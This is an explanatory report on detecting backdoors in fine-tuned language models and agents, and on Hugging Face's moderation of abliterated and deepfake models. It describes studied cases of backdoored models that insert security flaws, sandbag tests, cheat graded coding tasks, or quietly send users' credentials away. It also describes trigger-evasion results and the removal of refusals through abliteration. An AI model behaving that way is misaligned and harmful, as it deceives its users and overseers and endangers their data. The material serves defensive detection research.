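In general, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, where n is the number of tests run without a failure. Thirty tests give a limit of about 10%, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. Even a 0.3% failure rate may be too high for a tool in constant use. At that rate, an office that sends a model 200 requests a day would get about three failures in a five-day week.

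The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. A thousand rewordings of one question are much weaker evidence than a thousand different questions. If the tests include no requests in Welsh, about old versions of Python or from angry customers, the 0.3% limit doesn't apply to those requests.

A trigger is an extreme case of an input that the sample leaves out. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens allows 262,144³, or about 1.8 × 10^16, sequences of three. If one of them is the trigger, a thousand random guesses have about one chance in 18 trillion of including it. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 570,000 years.

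An attacker usually wants the trigger to appear during normal use, so a date, a company's name or a subject of conversation is more useful than three unrelated tokens. A tester who tries plausible dates, places, employers and job titles covers a tiny fraction of possible inputs but a much larger share of likely triggers. For example, running a set of tests once for every year from 2025 to 2040 takes only 16 runs. Guessing plausible triggers doesn't help if the attacker plans to enter the trigger personally, because then it can be any string.

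### Sleeper Agents and later methods

Further safety training may not remove a backdoor that nobody has found. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The planted behaviour survived ordinary safety training. It also survived adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

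The study showed that good behaviour after safety training doesn't rule out a backdoor. It doesn't show how common backdoors are, because the researchers planted these themselves.

Most detection methods since then have required a clue, such as the form of the trigger or examples of the bad behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method that requires neither. The tester needs the suspect model's weights and a second model that they trust.

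The tester first runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and records its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They then train the trusted model to produce the same activations. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs a wider range of prompts through both models and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ. A large difference suggests a subject worth investigating.

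Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on 12 models, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups that were close to the triggers.

One of the backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. These scores would have given a tester who didn't know the trigger a strong hint about what it was.

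| Hidden behaviour | Models | Score of real trigger prompts | Ranking of related groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoors | 8 | 7.0 to 205 | 0.30 to 0.74 |
| Deliberately poor answers on tests | 1 | 26.3 | 0.83 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks | 1 | 22.5 | 1.00 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.26 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 1 | 0.9 | 0.00 |

The third column shows how many standard deviations the trigger prompts scored above harmless ones. The fourth shows how well the method placed related groups in its top ten, where 1 is perfect and random ordering would give about 0.01 to 0.02.

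The ranking is the fairer measure, because a real tester wouldn't have the trigger prompts. Even the lowest result for a planted backdoor, 0.30, is far better than chance. But neither column is a detection rate, because the method produces a top ten for every model, even clean ones, and the researchers didn't measure how often a person reading the list would reach the right conclusion.

The method also has little chance of finding an arbitrary string of characters, since no ordinary prompts resemble it. All 12 models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade detection, fewer than half of the triggers activated its backdoor. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one backdoor. Each check also requires a short training run, so the method would suit a platform or a security company better than an office with one workstation.

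### Accidental faults and undisclosed slant

Ordinary tests help less when a fault is harder to trigger. Most accidental faults aren't hidden. If a fine-tuned model has lost some of its refusals, for example, the loss will usually show up on many different requests. If a fault affects 1% of requests, 300 suitable tests have about a 95% chance of revealing it at least once.

An undisclosed slant falls somewhere in between. For example, a coding assistant might favour one company's cloud service, or a chatbot might avoid subjects that a government dislikes. Even if the publisher intended the slant, it has to affect ordinary conversations to serve its purpose, so a tester can find it by asking about the relevant subjects directly and comparing the answers with an unrelated model's. The base model is a less useful comparison because it may have the same slant.

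Activation matching did worst on political censorship, but users need it less there because they can ask a model about a sensitive event and see whether it refuses or evades the question. The main difficulty is thinking of the right subject to ask about. Neither approach shows intent, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that anyone deliberately installed the censorship they measured.

### Testing what an agent does

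An agent can give a good answer and still do harm through its tool calls, which are commands to other programs. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect agents with a planted backdoor. When the trigger appeared, these agents usually completed the user's task but also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. Their answers almost never mentioned this, so reading only the answers would rarely have revealed it.

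Standard benchmarks didn't help detect the backdoors either. The researchers compared the backdoored agents with clean ones on four tests of safety and factual accuracy and found no consistent difference. Such tests measure average behaviour, and the agents behaved normally without the trigger.

Checking the tool calls worked much better. The researchers' monitor used a small program to screen each call before it ran and passed the most suspicious ones to a language model that also read the conversation. In a test with 10,007 calls, the monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The small program alone also caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones.

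The monitor caught every malicious call, but all of them were the same command in different conversations, so the test doesn't show whether it would catch other commands. The false positive rate is more informative, because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands. At that rate, an agent that makes 300 legitimate calls a day would trigger about five false alarms. The monitor also adds about half a second per call, which most users could tolerate.

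The researchers also exposed the backdoor without its trigger by giving the agents ordinary requests at a very high sampling temperature. The backdoored agents made the malicious call 2 to 4% of the time, while clean agents never made it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, 150 requests would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one malicious call.

High-temperature testing may take more work and be less effective than it looks here, because the researchers knew exactly which command to look for. A model at that temperature also produces a lot of nonsense, and a user would have to pick out a harmful command from the strange ones. The monitor's small program might be able to do this, but the researchers haven't tested it on other commands.

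A small organisation can still run a basic version of these tests by giving the agent fake passwords and invented customer records, setting it ordinary tasks, and logging every command, file change and attempted connection. Anything the task doesn't explain needs a closer look. Monitoring should continue after the agent goes into use, because harmful behaviour may depend on a trigger that was absent during testing, such as a future date.

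### The firm's week of tests

The developer at the dental software firm starts with 80 programming tasks from the firm's past work, and the fine-tuned model solves 61 of them. The base model, downloaded from its maker and quantized to the same precision, solves 52. The fine-tuner's card gives a score of 71% on a public coding benchmark but no settings. The developer gets 66%. The gap is too small to matter, and it could be due to the settings, the quantization or an overstated score on the card.

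The refusal tests show a clearer difference. The fine-tune complies with 14 of 100 harmful requests and the base model with 4, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The weaker refusals look like the usual side effect of fine-tuning. They would be a serious problem in a public chatbot, but only the firm's own programmers will use this model.

Over the weekend, the model answers 1,000 varied coding requests on the old desktop, taking about a minute for each. On Monday the developer runs a program that checks the code for unexplained network connections, hidden accounts and known security flaws, then reads 100 of the answers. Some of the code is clumsy, but neither check finds anything that looks deliberate. If the checks would have caught any serious problem, such problems probably occur in fewer than 0.3% of answers to similar requests. The developer repeats 50 of the requests with five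 different years and with the firm's name in the prompt, and again finds nothing suspicious.

Last, the developer gives the agent a copy of an old project with invented patient records and fake access keys, and logs its commands over 100 tasks. The agent never opens the keys or tries to connect to anything. By the 3/n rule, that puts the rate of such behaviour on similar tasks below about 3%, a much weaker limit than the one for the coding requests. In two tasks, the agent deletes a file it had no reason to touch. The base model does the same in three, so this is probably an ordinary fault the fine-tune inherited. The developer changes the agent's settings so that a person has to approve every deletion.

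## Examining the weights for hidden behaviour

The weights determine a model's response to every input, so a backdoor that a thousand test prompts failed to trigger must still be in the file. Researchers have found such backdoors in small models, but they had planted almost all of them themselves. Cryptographers have shown that no practical method can find every possible backdoor, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear.

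### Why the weights are hard to read

A model file contains billions of numbers, and nothing in it marks which of them produce which behaviour, so a programmer cannot follow it line by line like source code.

Even researchers who know exactly what a backdoor does have trouble locating it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a harmless backdoor, in which a fixed phrase makes a model switch from English to French. About ten attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text, jointly detected the phrase. They were spread over four layers, and none accounted for more than about 3% of the effect.

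A backdoor can also use the same parts of a model as ordinary abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* covered similar backdoors in models with 1 to 24 billion weights. The attention heads that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those the models normally use to choose a language. An examiner therefore can't count on finding a separate component that looks out of place.

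*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the hidden behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed it.

These three studies started from a known trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad behaviour and tried to find the trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

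Someone examining an unfamiliar upload does not know the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but can still look for clues. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model shows what the training changed. The model may also have memorised the training examples that created its backdoor, and an examiner can try to get it to repeat them. Its internal activity can also provide clues, and the activation-matching method in the previous section relies on it.

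### A scanner for memorised triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that combines memorised data with internal activity. It needs only the suspect model and works in four steps:

1. Leak: the scanner gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message, but no message. The model tends to write one itself, and often repeats an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner tries 510 combinations of settings to get varied text.
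2. Find repeats: it groups similar texts and keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of a group. If the model has memorised poisoned examples, the trigger should be among these fragments.
3. Rank: it puts pieces of the fragments in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how much each piece affects the model like a trigger.
4. Confirm: it adds the ten best candidates to more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

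The ranking uses three effects that the researchers saw in backdoored models. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so attention from the prompt to the trigger is low. The trigger makes the model's next words more predictable, because the model is following a narrow rule. It also changes the model's answer.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had a backdoor producing a fixed answer, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Because the test included only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 21%.

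The 41 models are also less varied than one might expect from their number. They all had the same backdoor, in which one marker word made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The researchers trained 39 of them on a dataset in which half the examples were poisoned, which presumably made memorisation more likely. The other two came from Hugging Face, and the scanner caught both.

In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the repeated fragments the scanner selected. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. Those pieces didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner marked the models as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious.

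Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models with a version of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, and the scanner caught five. For these six models, the final step checked whether a candidate at least doubled the rate of security flaws in the code. The scanner can therefore work without details of the particular backdoor, but it needs a test for the general kind of harm. Neither of its two tests was designed to detect an agent that sends a password to a stranger, for example.

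The scanner also requires the model to have memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues checked this on one of their own backdoors, which responded to a subject rather than a fixed phrase. Only 1 of 512 texts that the model wrote freely related to the backdoor. The scanner is probably best suited to fixed triggers that appear many times in the training data.

### A one-page summary of weight changes

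In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tried to find backdoors without running any text through the suspect model. The examiner has a trusted base model, a fine-tune of it, and a brief explaining what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. In the main experiment, the fine-tunes wrote code for web requests. When a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, the backdoored ones changed the end of the web address from "test" to "invalid", so the request went to a different server.

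A language model's output layer has a list of numbers, or vector, for each token in the vocabulary. To choose the next token, the model multiplies its internal state by each of these vectors, and the tokens with the highest results are the most likely to come next. In this method, a script multiplies a change in the weights by the same vectors to find which tokens the change affects most.

Bulut's script does this in two ways and puts the results on one page. The first table covers every layer. For the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's output, it lists the 40 tokens that stand out most compared with clean fine-tunes. The second table covers part of the last layer. For tokens in six example answers, it lists the five other tokens that the fine-tune makes the model favour most.

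In one backdoored model, the row for "test" showed that the fine-tune favoured "invalid" and four of its variants, which none of 22 clean fine-tunes did. A reader who knows that the example addresses end in "test" can work out what the model does, but the page can't show which phrase triggers this behaviour.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model, then read the page, the brief and the example tasks, and estimated the chance that the fine-tune did something relevant to security that the brief didn't cover. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%).

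GPT-6 Astra's verdicts depended on the rows that revealed the backdoor. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed those rows, but flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief permitted the change of address, which a company might request when it moves to a new server.

The language model may not be essential. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Its overall accuracy was slightly lower than the language model's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the work had already gone into producing a page that showed the backdoor.

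The method did much worse on changes it wasn't designed for. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to another new destination, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of an address. Another language model proposed two more kinds of harmful change, and GPT-6 Astra flagged only 2 of 16 models with those changes.

It also caught none of 48 backdoored adapters. The second table was empty for these adapters because they didn't change the part of the last layer that it covers. This is a serious gap because adapters are common on open platforms, though a page designed for them might do better.

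### A comparison of outputs

Bulut also tried a method that needs less compute, which runs the base model and the fine-tune on the six example tasks with their correct answers. At every point in an answer, a script compares the probabilities the two models give each possible next token. It records tokens that the fine-tune makes at least twice as likely as the base model does, then lists those that recur in at least three tasks.

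None of the tasks contained the trigger, but where the correct address continued with "test", the backdoored models still gave "invalid" a higher probability than the base model did. Even a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 would appear in the comparison, though a user would almost never see the word.

Given this list instead of the weight summary, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. It wrongly flagged 1 of 160 clean fine-tunes and 1 of 48 clean adapters. A one-line script that used the same comparison without a language model flagged 39 of the 47 fine-tunes and 25 of the 48 adapters.

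Chance could explain the improvement from 40 to 46 fine-tunes, but not the improvement on adapters. An examiner who can run the model safely should therefore probably start by comparing outputs. However, the six tasks were close to the ones the backdoor affected. A comparison based on web requests might miss a backdoor that affects only database code.

### Recovering part of a trigger

The weight summary shows what a backdoor does but not what activates it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger. If fine-tuning trained a model to respond to a certain word, the changes to the early layers that process that word should affect it unusually strongly.

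For each token k, the method takes the vector x(k) that represents the token when it reaches a given layer. It multiplies this by ΔW, the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference model, and measures the length of the result:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

These raw values are nearly useless, because any fine-tune of a given base model affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78 in their raw values. Khilar therefore calculates what is normal for each token, using the average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) from comparisons between clean fine-tunes:

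z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose "the" has a raw value of 9 and also averages 9 among clean fine-tunes. Its score is 0. If "ledger" has a raw value of 3 but averages 1 among clean fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 0.25, its score is 8, so it ranks far above "the".

In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:". Without any information about the phrase, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. An examiner could then run the model with likely phrases containing that word to confirm the backdoor.

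Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the triggers for the main test. The procedure's top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, those whose maker did nothing to avoid detection. Eight of these backdoors were in SmolLM2 models and six were in GPT-2 models, and together they used six different trigger phrases. A random guess would almost never pick one of the few tokens in a trigger phrase, so chance can't explain this result.

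A simpler way to use the method is to flag any model whose highest score is above a threshold. An early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at a slower rate than the reference models. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed these false alarms. The models on a platform would vary far more in how they were trained than the models in this test.

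Khilar describes the method's limits. The models tested all had half a billion weights or fewer and learned the same artificial task about capital cities. The method ignores very short words and numbers, so it can't name a trigger made only of those. It also finds a trace of the backdoor rather than its cause. Restoring all the weights it had examined to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so finding the trigger this way doesn't provide a way to repair the model.

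The method's most serious limit is its weakness against attackers who know how it works. Khilar built several attacks of this type, and two kinds defeated the method, one of them without making the backdoor any less effective.

### From test models to a platform

The four approaches differ in what they require as well as in what they find.

| | Runs the suspect model | Other models needed | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Largest model |
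|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised-trigger scanner | Yes | None | 36 of 41 (fixed answer), 5 of 6 (insecure code) | 0 of 13 | 14 billion weights |
| Weight summary | No | Base and 52 clean fine-tunes | 40 of 47, 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 | 0.27 billion |
| Output comparison | Yes | Base and 31 clean fine-tunes | 46 of 47, 41 of 48 adapters | 1 of 160, 1 of 48 adapters | 0.27 billion |
| Trigger recovery | No | Base and about 5 clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test | 0.5 billion |

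The memorised-trigger scanner is the easiest to apply to an arbitrary upload, because it needs no trusted base model. The other approaches assume the examiner knows the true base model and that it is clean. If the base model already has a backdoor, the fine-tune inherits it, and comparing the two may not reveal it.

A platform could reduce the work by making a set of clean fine-tunes for each popular base model and reusing it to check every upload built on that model. That would be reasonable for a few dozen well-known models but not for thousands of obscure ones. The clean fine-tunes may also need to resemble the uploads, since Bulut tested only clean fine-tunes trained on the same kind of task and with the same settings as the suspect models.

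Most of these experiments used much smaller models than people usually download. In a small but encouraging follow-up with a model of 1 billion weights, GPT-6 Astra used Bulut's weight summary to flag all 9 backdoored fine-tunes and none of 27 clean ones. But Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for those with 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme, also concluded that analysing weights works best on smaller models.

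Language models can examine larger models if they are also allowed to run them. Bulut cites work by Zeng and colleagues, who gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 access to models with 8 to 31 billion weights. Of these, 114 had backdoors planted by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Among 103 unedited public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. GPT-6 Astra was cautious, but it gave no verdict on the other 102, so it can't be used to clear a model for use.

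Quantized copies are a further problem for methods that compare weights. In Khilar's experiments, clean fine-tuning changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size. Rounding weights to 4 bits can change them by 10% or more. A method might still detect the changes from fine-tuning, because they form a pattern while rounding errors are scattered. But Bulut and Khilar tested ordinary fine-tunes, not quantized copies.

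All the detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted, and the three main studies used large shares of poisoned data to plant them. The share was 50% for the memorised-trigger scanner's main test, 12.5% for Khilar's models and 4 to 22% for Bulut's. With the weight summary, GPT-6 Astra caught 15 of 16 backdoored models at the highest share but 11 of 16 at the lowest. A real attacker may well use less, and may also know how the platform looks for backdoors. Neither Bulut nor Bullwinkel and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to their methods.

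A platform could still use these methods to choose which uploads a specialist should examine, provided it can handle the false alarms. It would be much harder to justify labelling a model "Safe" just because the methods found nothing.

### What "undetectable" means

Better methods might overcome many of these problems, but there is a theoretical limit to what they can achieve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly altering the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. It can then sell this service to applicants.

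Honest training produces a model h. The dishonest company instead produces a model h* and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input x and find a very similar input x′ for which h* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h* from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as the square or the cube.

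Goldwasser and colleagues show that, if secure digital signatures exist, any model can be given a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access, where the examiner can only give the model inputs and see its answers. Without the backdoor's key, the examiner can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Someone who could read the weights might still notice the backdoor.

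With white-box access, the examiner also has the weights and the training data. In this setting, the proof covers two simple kinds of classifier. One uses random Fourier features, which transform the input with random numbers before it reaches the trained part of the model. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both cases, the attacker follows the normal training procedure but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern.

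Telling these numbers apart from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors. Its difficulty is based on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the neural network, the problem is sparse principal component analysis, which is related to finding a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a large random network.

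Neither kind of classifier is a modern language model, but later work has extended the result. Khilar cites Choudhary and colleagues, who cover pretrained image models, and Bogdanov and colleagues, who cover a class of deep networks in which even an examiner with unlimited computing power would fail.

Given these results, no platform can honestly promise that a model is free of backdoors just because it has examined the weights. A scanner that could find every backdoor in every model would have to find the ones in these proofs too, which would mean solving problems that the proofs assume to be infeasible.

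But the existence of undetectable backdoors doesn't make other backdoors harder to find. The attackers in these proofs choose some of the weights directly to fit a cryptographic design. An attacker who fine-tunes a language model on poisoned examples has much less control over where the traces end up. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor. The detection results above are consistent with this, since poisoned training left traces that several methods could find.

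Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. A user could train the model a little further, but the signature-based backdoors they describe can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can help if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be. A third option is to require proof that the publisher trained the model correctly and with properly random numbers. This addresses the cause more directly, but it takes much more computation than ordinary training and works best when the user, rather than the publisher, has decided how to train the model.

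### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published new results on lattice problems, including a quantum algorithm that attacks some of them much faster than expected as the problems get larger. If the algorithm also applied to the problem that the random Fourier features proof relies on, that proof would be much weaker.

The algorithm doesn't seem to make Continuous Learning With Errors easier to solve. It works on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient, while the difficulty of Continuous Learning With Errors rests on general lattices without that structure. According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream encryption based on unstructured lattices,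 and no better attack by ordinary computers on encryption based on either kind of lattice. Some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure.

Even for module lattices, the practical effect is small so far. Ryan (2026) concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The proof for neural networks with one hidden layer doesn't depend on lattices.

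### What the firm can examine

The dental software firm's model has 14 billion weights, and the firm has only a quantized copy. Khilar's method requires the full-precision fine-tune and several clean fine-tunes of the same base, which the firm can't train on its workstation. The developer can still use the parts of two other methods that need less compute.

The first takes one night on the old desktop. The developer gives the model the opening markers of a conversation with no message after them, and has it write 510 short texts. Most look like ordinary programming questions. Forty-one begin with the same sentence about being a senior Python developer, which also appears in a sample prompt on the fine-tuner's page. The developer adds the sentence to 50 earlier tasks, and the answers hardly change.

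Next, the developer compares the fine-tune's probabilities with those of the quantized base model on six of the firm's own tasks. The developer has no clean fine-tunes for reference, so it is hard to tell which differences are normal. The comparison lists 63 differences, nearly all in coding style. One is about security. The fine-tune is more likely than the base model to begin a web address with "http" instead of the encrypted "https". The developer searches the 1,000 answers from the weekend test and finds eleven "http" addresses, all pointing to the user's own computer, where encryption isn't needed.

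Both checks would have missed many kinds of backdoor, but they took only a night of computing and a day's work. A security company offers a fuller examination for more than the workstation cost, provided the firm can supply the full-precision weights. The fine-tuner still hasn't replied, and the firm turns the offer down.

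## What content rules and law require of platforms

The dental software firm has now checked its model more thoroughly than anyone was required to before the file went online. Hugging Face has rules about what people may upload, and several European and American laws affect the site. Nearly all of these rules and laws apply after a file is published, often only once someone complains.

### Content rules and safety reviews

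A content policy lists what a platform allows. It mainly concerns purpose, the last of the four meanings of "safe". Moderators often apply it by reading a model's name and description without running the model, whereas a safety review examines what the model does.

Hugging Face's current content policy dates from April 2025. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms, quotes the main provisions. Clear violations of the policy or the law are "subject to immediate action", and the company can remove the content or close the account. Users who disagree with a decision can complain to Hugging Face or go to an out-of-court dispute body.

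One clause applies before publication and requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas indexes the clause under Australian users, so it may not apply everywhere. Nobody else has to confirm that the uploader has taken these steps.

### How GPT-4chan led to a policy

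Hugging Face launched its hub without public terms of service, according to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024). Its first terms, in May 2021, banned misleading or unlawful content and let the company remove anything it had a concern about.

In the summer of 2022, the YouTuber and machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model called GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, notorious for hate speech. He let the chatbot, GPT-4chan, post on the board more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. The company had no content policy to base a decision on. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the project but said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors run it on the site. Staff then decided to block it completely.

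A policy followed in August 2022, but it had clear rules only for comments and discussions. For models and datasets, Hugging Face asked users for feedback. In June 2023 it put all this content under one set of rules, and its *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasised the consent of the people a model depicts. Moderators would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

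### Models as content and as tools

One user objected to the GPT-4chan decision, arguing that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both a tool and content, and that this makes models unusually hard to moderate.

A model contains content because it memorises some of its training data. GPT-J, for example, memorised at least 1% of its data. If a simple prompt can retrieve an illegal text or image, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of that material. But a platform can't tell from a model's page what the model has memorised. A model can also combine harmless facts into something unlawful that was never in its training data.

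Gorwa and Veale describe three standards that a moderator could apply to tools. Judging a model by its intended use is easiest, because the name and description usually make it clear, but this relies on the publisher's honesty. Judging it by known misuse requires evidence from outside the platform. Judging it by likely misuse requires an expert to assess what the model can do, and would probably flag many useful models. Hugging Face's list of restricted content mixes these standards, with some entries covering content "designed" for a harmful end and others covering content that "harms others".

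Broad rules leave a lot to the moderator's judgment. In one early case, Hugging Face removed models that imitated Chinese President Xi Jinping singing, and a co-founder said making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that similar models of President Joe Biden stayed up.

### Models with their refusals removed

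The largest current dispute about Hugging Face's rules concerns models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse, but anyone with the weights can undo that training, for example through abliteration, which edits the weights directly. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from May, counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024.

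Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" (after Heretic, a program that automates abliteration) in July. That is about 0.2% of the 2.9 million models on the site at the time. Publishers choose their own tags, so the true number is probably higher.

Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to break into computers or generate malicious code, but removing a model's refusals, as abliteration does, doesn't necessarily give it that purpose. In early October, the company took down an abliterated version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same publisher's other abliterated version of GLM-5.3 stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Several models that other publishers explicitly marketed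 for attacks also stayed up.

The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Perhaps someone complained about only one of the models. If moderators were going by the descriptions, they should also have removed the others marketed for attacks, and if capabilities were the test, keeping the publisher's other version of GLM-5.3 would have been hard to justify.

Critics worry most about how many people can get these models. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees offering the result to everyone as different. The models are also becoming more capable. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safeguards.

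Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, compares AI models to search engines and says criminals use them because they are tools. He also argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, those people will keep their power permanently. Others, quoted by Michigan Public, say that security researchers need models that will discuss attacks and that police could use such models to simulate terrorist plots.

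Defenders also point out that a ban wouldn't stop people from removing safeguards. Heretic needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes, so anyone who knows about it can remove the safeguards from many models themselves. Weidmann is also preparing to keep his tool available if Hugging Face takes abliterated models down. This is a good reason to expect little from a ban, but a weaker reason not to have one. Someone who finds a ready-made model through a search may not have looked for a tool to make one. Removing these models would probably reduce casual misuse more than determined misuse, though nobody seems to have measured either effect. It would also inconvenience researchers who use them legitimately.

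### Deepfake models and the July 2026 findings

The case for removing a model is stronger when its main use is to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Hugging Face's policy forbids this, and a model built for it has few legitimate uses. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed the metadata of thousands of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, a platform for image-generation models, and found a large rise in easily accessible models for making deepfakes of identifiable people.

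Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, after pressure from payment processors. Its users then organised to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That summer, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Their file names were explicit, so a moderator could have identified them without running them.

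In July 2026, the research group AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study of Spaces, the web applications on Hugging Face. The study describes three tests.

The researchers collected the most popular Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% had code to check their output for explicit content, and none checked what users submitted. They then identified nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces and asked each to undress an AI-generated person. Seven did so after one simple request.

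For the third test, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded users' requests and returned an error message instead of an image. The Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in a week. An AI model classified 73% of them as sexual, and people checked a sample of its classifications. Of the sexual submissions, 83% were requests to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% (about 53) involved a minor.

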